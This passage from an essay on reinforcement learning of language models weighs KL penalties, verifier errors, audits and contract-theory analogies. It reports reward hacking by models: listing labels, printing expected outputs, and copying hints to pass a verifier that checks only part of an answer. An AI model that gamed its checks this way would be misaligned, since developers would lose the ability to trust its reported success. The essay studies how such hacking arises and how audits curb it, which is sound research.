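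Developers therefore tend to strengthen the reward as measurement improves, as both accounts predict. Cases where the two predictions differ are more informative, and they give the multitask argument some support. Developers who care only about mathematics tend to drop the penalty, while several of those who want to preserve other abilities keep some of it.

### Memory, distance and faulty code

Dropping the penalty saves memory, but that can't explain why developers treat mathematics differently from chat, since a reference model takes up as much space in either case. It also doesn't fit DeepSeek-V3.2, where a single run covers all the domains, so the reference model has to be available if any of them uses the penalty.

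The explanation that reasoning models must travel a long way is stronger. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) considers a model that finds the right answer to a problem once in N attempts. Even with a perfect verifier, getting it to give that answer a share η of the time requires a KL divergence of at least roughly

η·log N − H(η)

where H(η) is never more than 0.7. For an answer that starts at one in a thousand and ends at 90%, this comes to about 5.9. With β = 0.04, the penalty would be 0.24, which is small beside the reward for a correct answer.

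A change in the whole style of reasoning can incur a much larger penalty. If it adds only 0.01 to the KL divergence at each token, the total over 5,000 tokens is 50. With the same β, the penalty would be 2, which equals the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer under DAPO's rule. This may be why *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a β of 0.04 delayed the collapse of mathematics training but substantially lowered accuracy. However, *FIPO* cites its developers' earlier finding that reinforcement learning changes only a few critical tokens. If that holds generally, the total divergence is modest and a small penalty should do little harm.

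Some of the penalty's bad reputation may also come from how people code it. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a common estimate of KL divergence can produce huge, noisy updates when the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) examines another version that doesn't restrain the policy at all, so a recipe that includes the penalty may still leave the policy unrestrained.

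A better test would keep the model and the problems the same, change only the quality of the measure, and see how the best β changes. Ackermann and colleagues' experiments come closest to this. Their KL penalty helped mathematics training more with an AI judge than with a fixed rule.

### What automatic checks miss

A verifier can reject good answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), rule-based verifiers accepted fewer than 60% of the correct answers in a dataset with varied answer formats. A verifier can also accept bad answers, since a program may pass the available tests but fail on inputs they leave out. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The models often just listed each example's label, and the verifier accepted this because it checked only the labels.

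Moya and colleagues ask whether a developer can fix such errors using only the training record: the prompts, answers, verifier's decisions and anything computed from them. They assume the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. They prove no method based on this record can be guaranteed to make hacks less common without also making correct answers less common.

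To prove this, suppose the verifier accepts two answers to a problem, A and B, but only one is correct. If A is correct, a successful method must lower the probability of B without lowering that of A, and it must do the reverse if B is correct. The verifier accepts both answers in either case, so the record of its decisions is the same. A method that relies only on this record therefore changes the model in the same way in both cases and fails in at least one, however many decisions the record contains.

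The same swap also restricts a developer who wants a more modest guarantee, that wrong answers not become more common and correct ones not become rarer. To satisfy this in both cases, the probabilities of A and B must stay unchanged. The only safe choice is then to learn nothing about these answers, which corresponds to paying a flat salary in contract theory.

A KL penalty depends on the policy and the reference but not on which answers are correct, so it runs into the same limit. It does restrict how far the probability of a hack can move from its starting value. In Moya and colleagues' idealized setting, if the starting model passes a share p₀ of the checks, that probability can change by at most

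√((1 − p₀)/(2β))

For a model that initially passes half the checks, this is below 1 only if β is above 0.25, and otherwise it rules nothing out. The penalties in the recipes above are smaller, often by a factor of a hundred or more.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold no matter which accepted answers are wrong, and many of those possibilities are implausible. Anyone who reads a program that merely prints the expected outputs can tell that it doesn't solve the problem, but that reader is adding information the verifier didn't have.

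### Auditing some of the answers

Moya and colleagues add that information through audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Their correction lowers the probability of the hacks that audits have found, but leaves out any part of that change that would affect how fast the overall acceptance rate is rising. Since every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, whatever probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers. The proof requires the audits to cover every hack the model might produce, and the correction to be strong enough to overcome the pull of the reward. Partial audits can also work if the hacks they catch are similar enough to the ones they miss.

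In their language-model experiment, a model with half a billion parameters had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying it was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When training included audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% of test answers were correct, and when it included audits of a random quarter of accepted answers, 95.2% were.

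The task made hacking unusually easy, and the audits were always correct. Still, the small difference between full and quarter audits is encouraging, because checking a quarter of the answers may be practical where checking all of them isn't. In a simpler simulation, the outcome of uncorrected training depended on the share of accepted answers that were hacks at the start. Correctness rose when that share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

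### When the penalty lowers accuracy

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show that a KL penalty can also preserve hacks that training would otherwise have removed. They used a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer. It had 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible answers each, and the model had about 100,000 parameters. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong.

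When each wrong answer passed on only one of the 64 problems, training without a penalty cut the hacked share to about 2.5%. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so if the verifier accepts "37" for one multiplication and rejects it for the other 63, the rejections teach the model to avoid "37" everywhere. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, it was never rejected, and with a somewhat larger learning rate the hacked share rose by 60 percentage points.

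At the optimum under a KL penalty, as with a capped reward, answers that earn the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the mix of correct and wrong answers among those accepted for each problem stays the same. Where training had been removing the hacks, raising β to 0.3 returned the hacked share to its original level and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. With the original mix, a model that passed every check would be right about 87% of the time, so the restored hacks account for roughly two-thirds of the loss. The rest comes from answers that the verifier rejects but the model still gives because of the penalty.

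The penalty therefore helps only if the starting model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach. It was not better here, but it would be with the wrong answer that passed everywhere. It is hard to know how much of this applies to large models, because Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers themselves, and whether training removed the isolated ones depended on the learning rate.

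### Restrictions in place of pay

Holmstrom and Milgrom call constraints "substitutes for performance incentives". In their model, an employee divides time between the job and private business, such as personal phone calls. The employer can ban a private activity but can't limit how long the employee spends on it, much as an office can enforce a ban on personal calls more easily than a 2% limit.

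Suppose an hour of work is worth 10 to the employer, and t hours of some private activity are worth 18t − 2t² to the employee. On a flat salary, the employee spends 4.5 hours on the activity, the point at which more time adds nothing. The activity is then worth 40.5, but the same hours of work would be worth 45, so a ban is better. With a commission of 6 an hour, the employee stops after 3 hours. The activity is then worth 36 against 30 for the work, so a ban would be wasteful. Better measurement allows a higher commission, which makes it safe to give employees more freedom. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure and reward.

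In training, a stronger reward often calls for more restrictions on the model, such as denying a coding agent write access to its tests. Higher commission draws an employee away from the telephone, so the employer can allow more freedom, but a stronger reward draws a model towards a hack because the hack itself earns reward. Strong incentives become useful once the hack is out of reach, as they did in the three-response example.

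Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing up jobs so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure, with pay tied closely to performance, and another does the rest. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers did something similar when they trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and search. However, the final stage of training combined the tasks again, because the developers used the specialists' answers to train a single model that has to do every job.

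### Best instrument or stopgap

Weakening the reward is hard to improve on when there is no practical way to check the neglected quality and nobody can say in advance which behaviour to forbid. A chatbot's tact with grieving users might be an example. Even then, weakening the reward works only if the starting model is already tactful.

Many neglected abilities can be rewarded directly. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model whose mathematics got much worse when it trained on chat without a penalty. A modified KL penalty preserved considerably more of its mathematics, with similar results on chat. Mathematics is easy to check, so the developer could also have rewarded it directly, as DeepSeek-V3.2's developers did by training on all their domains at once.

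When a reward is hard to write, training on ordinary text may work instead. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared KL penalties with continued practice on the kind of text used to train the model before reinforcement learning. All five mixtures of mathematics training and text led to higher scores than any of the KL penalties on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge that the reward ignored. The weaker penalties, however, led to higher accuracy in programming.

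If the verifier makes errors, a penalty can delay the harm they cause while the developer finds and repairs them. Which errors the developer repairs matters as much as how many. Li and colleagues trained models with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared by all the problems and one specific to each. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7% accuracy, and removing the specific ones led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The verifier's score stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would not have known which repair was better.
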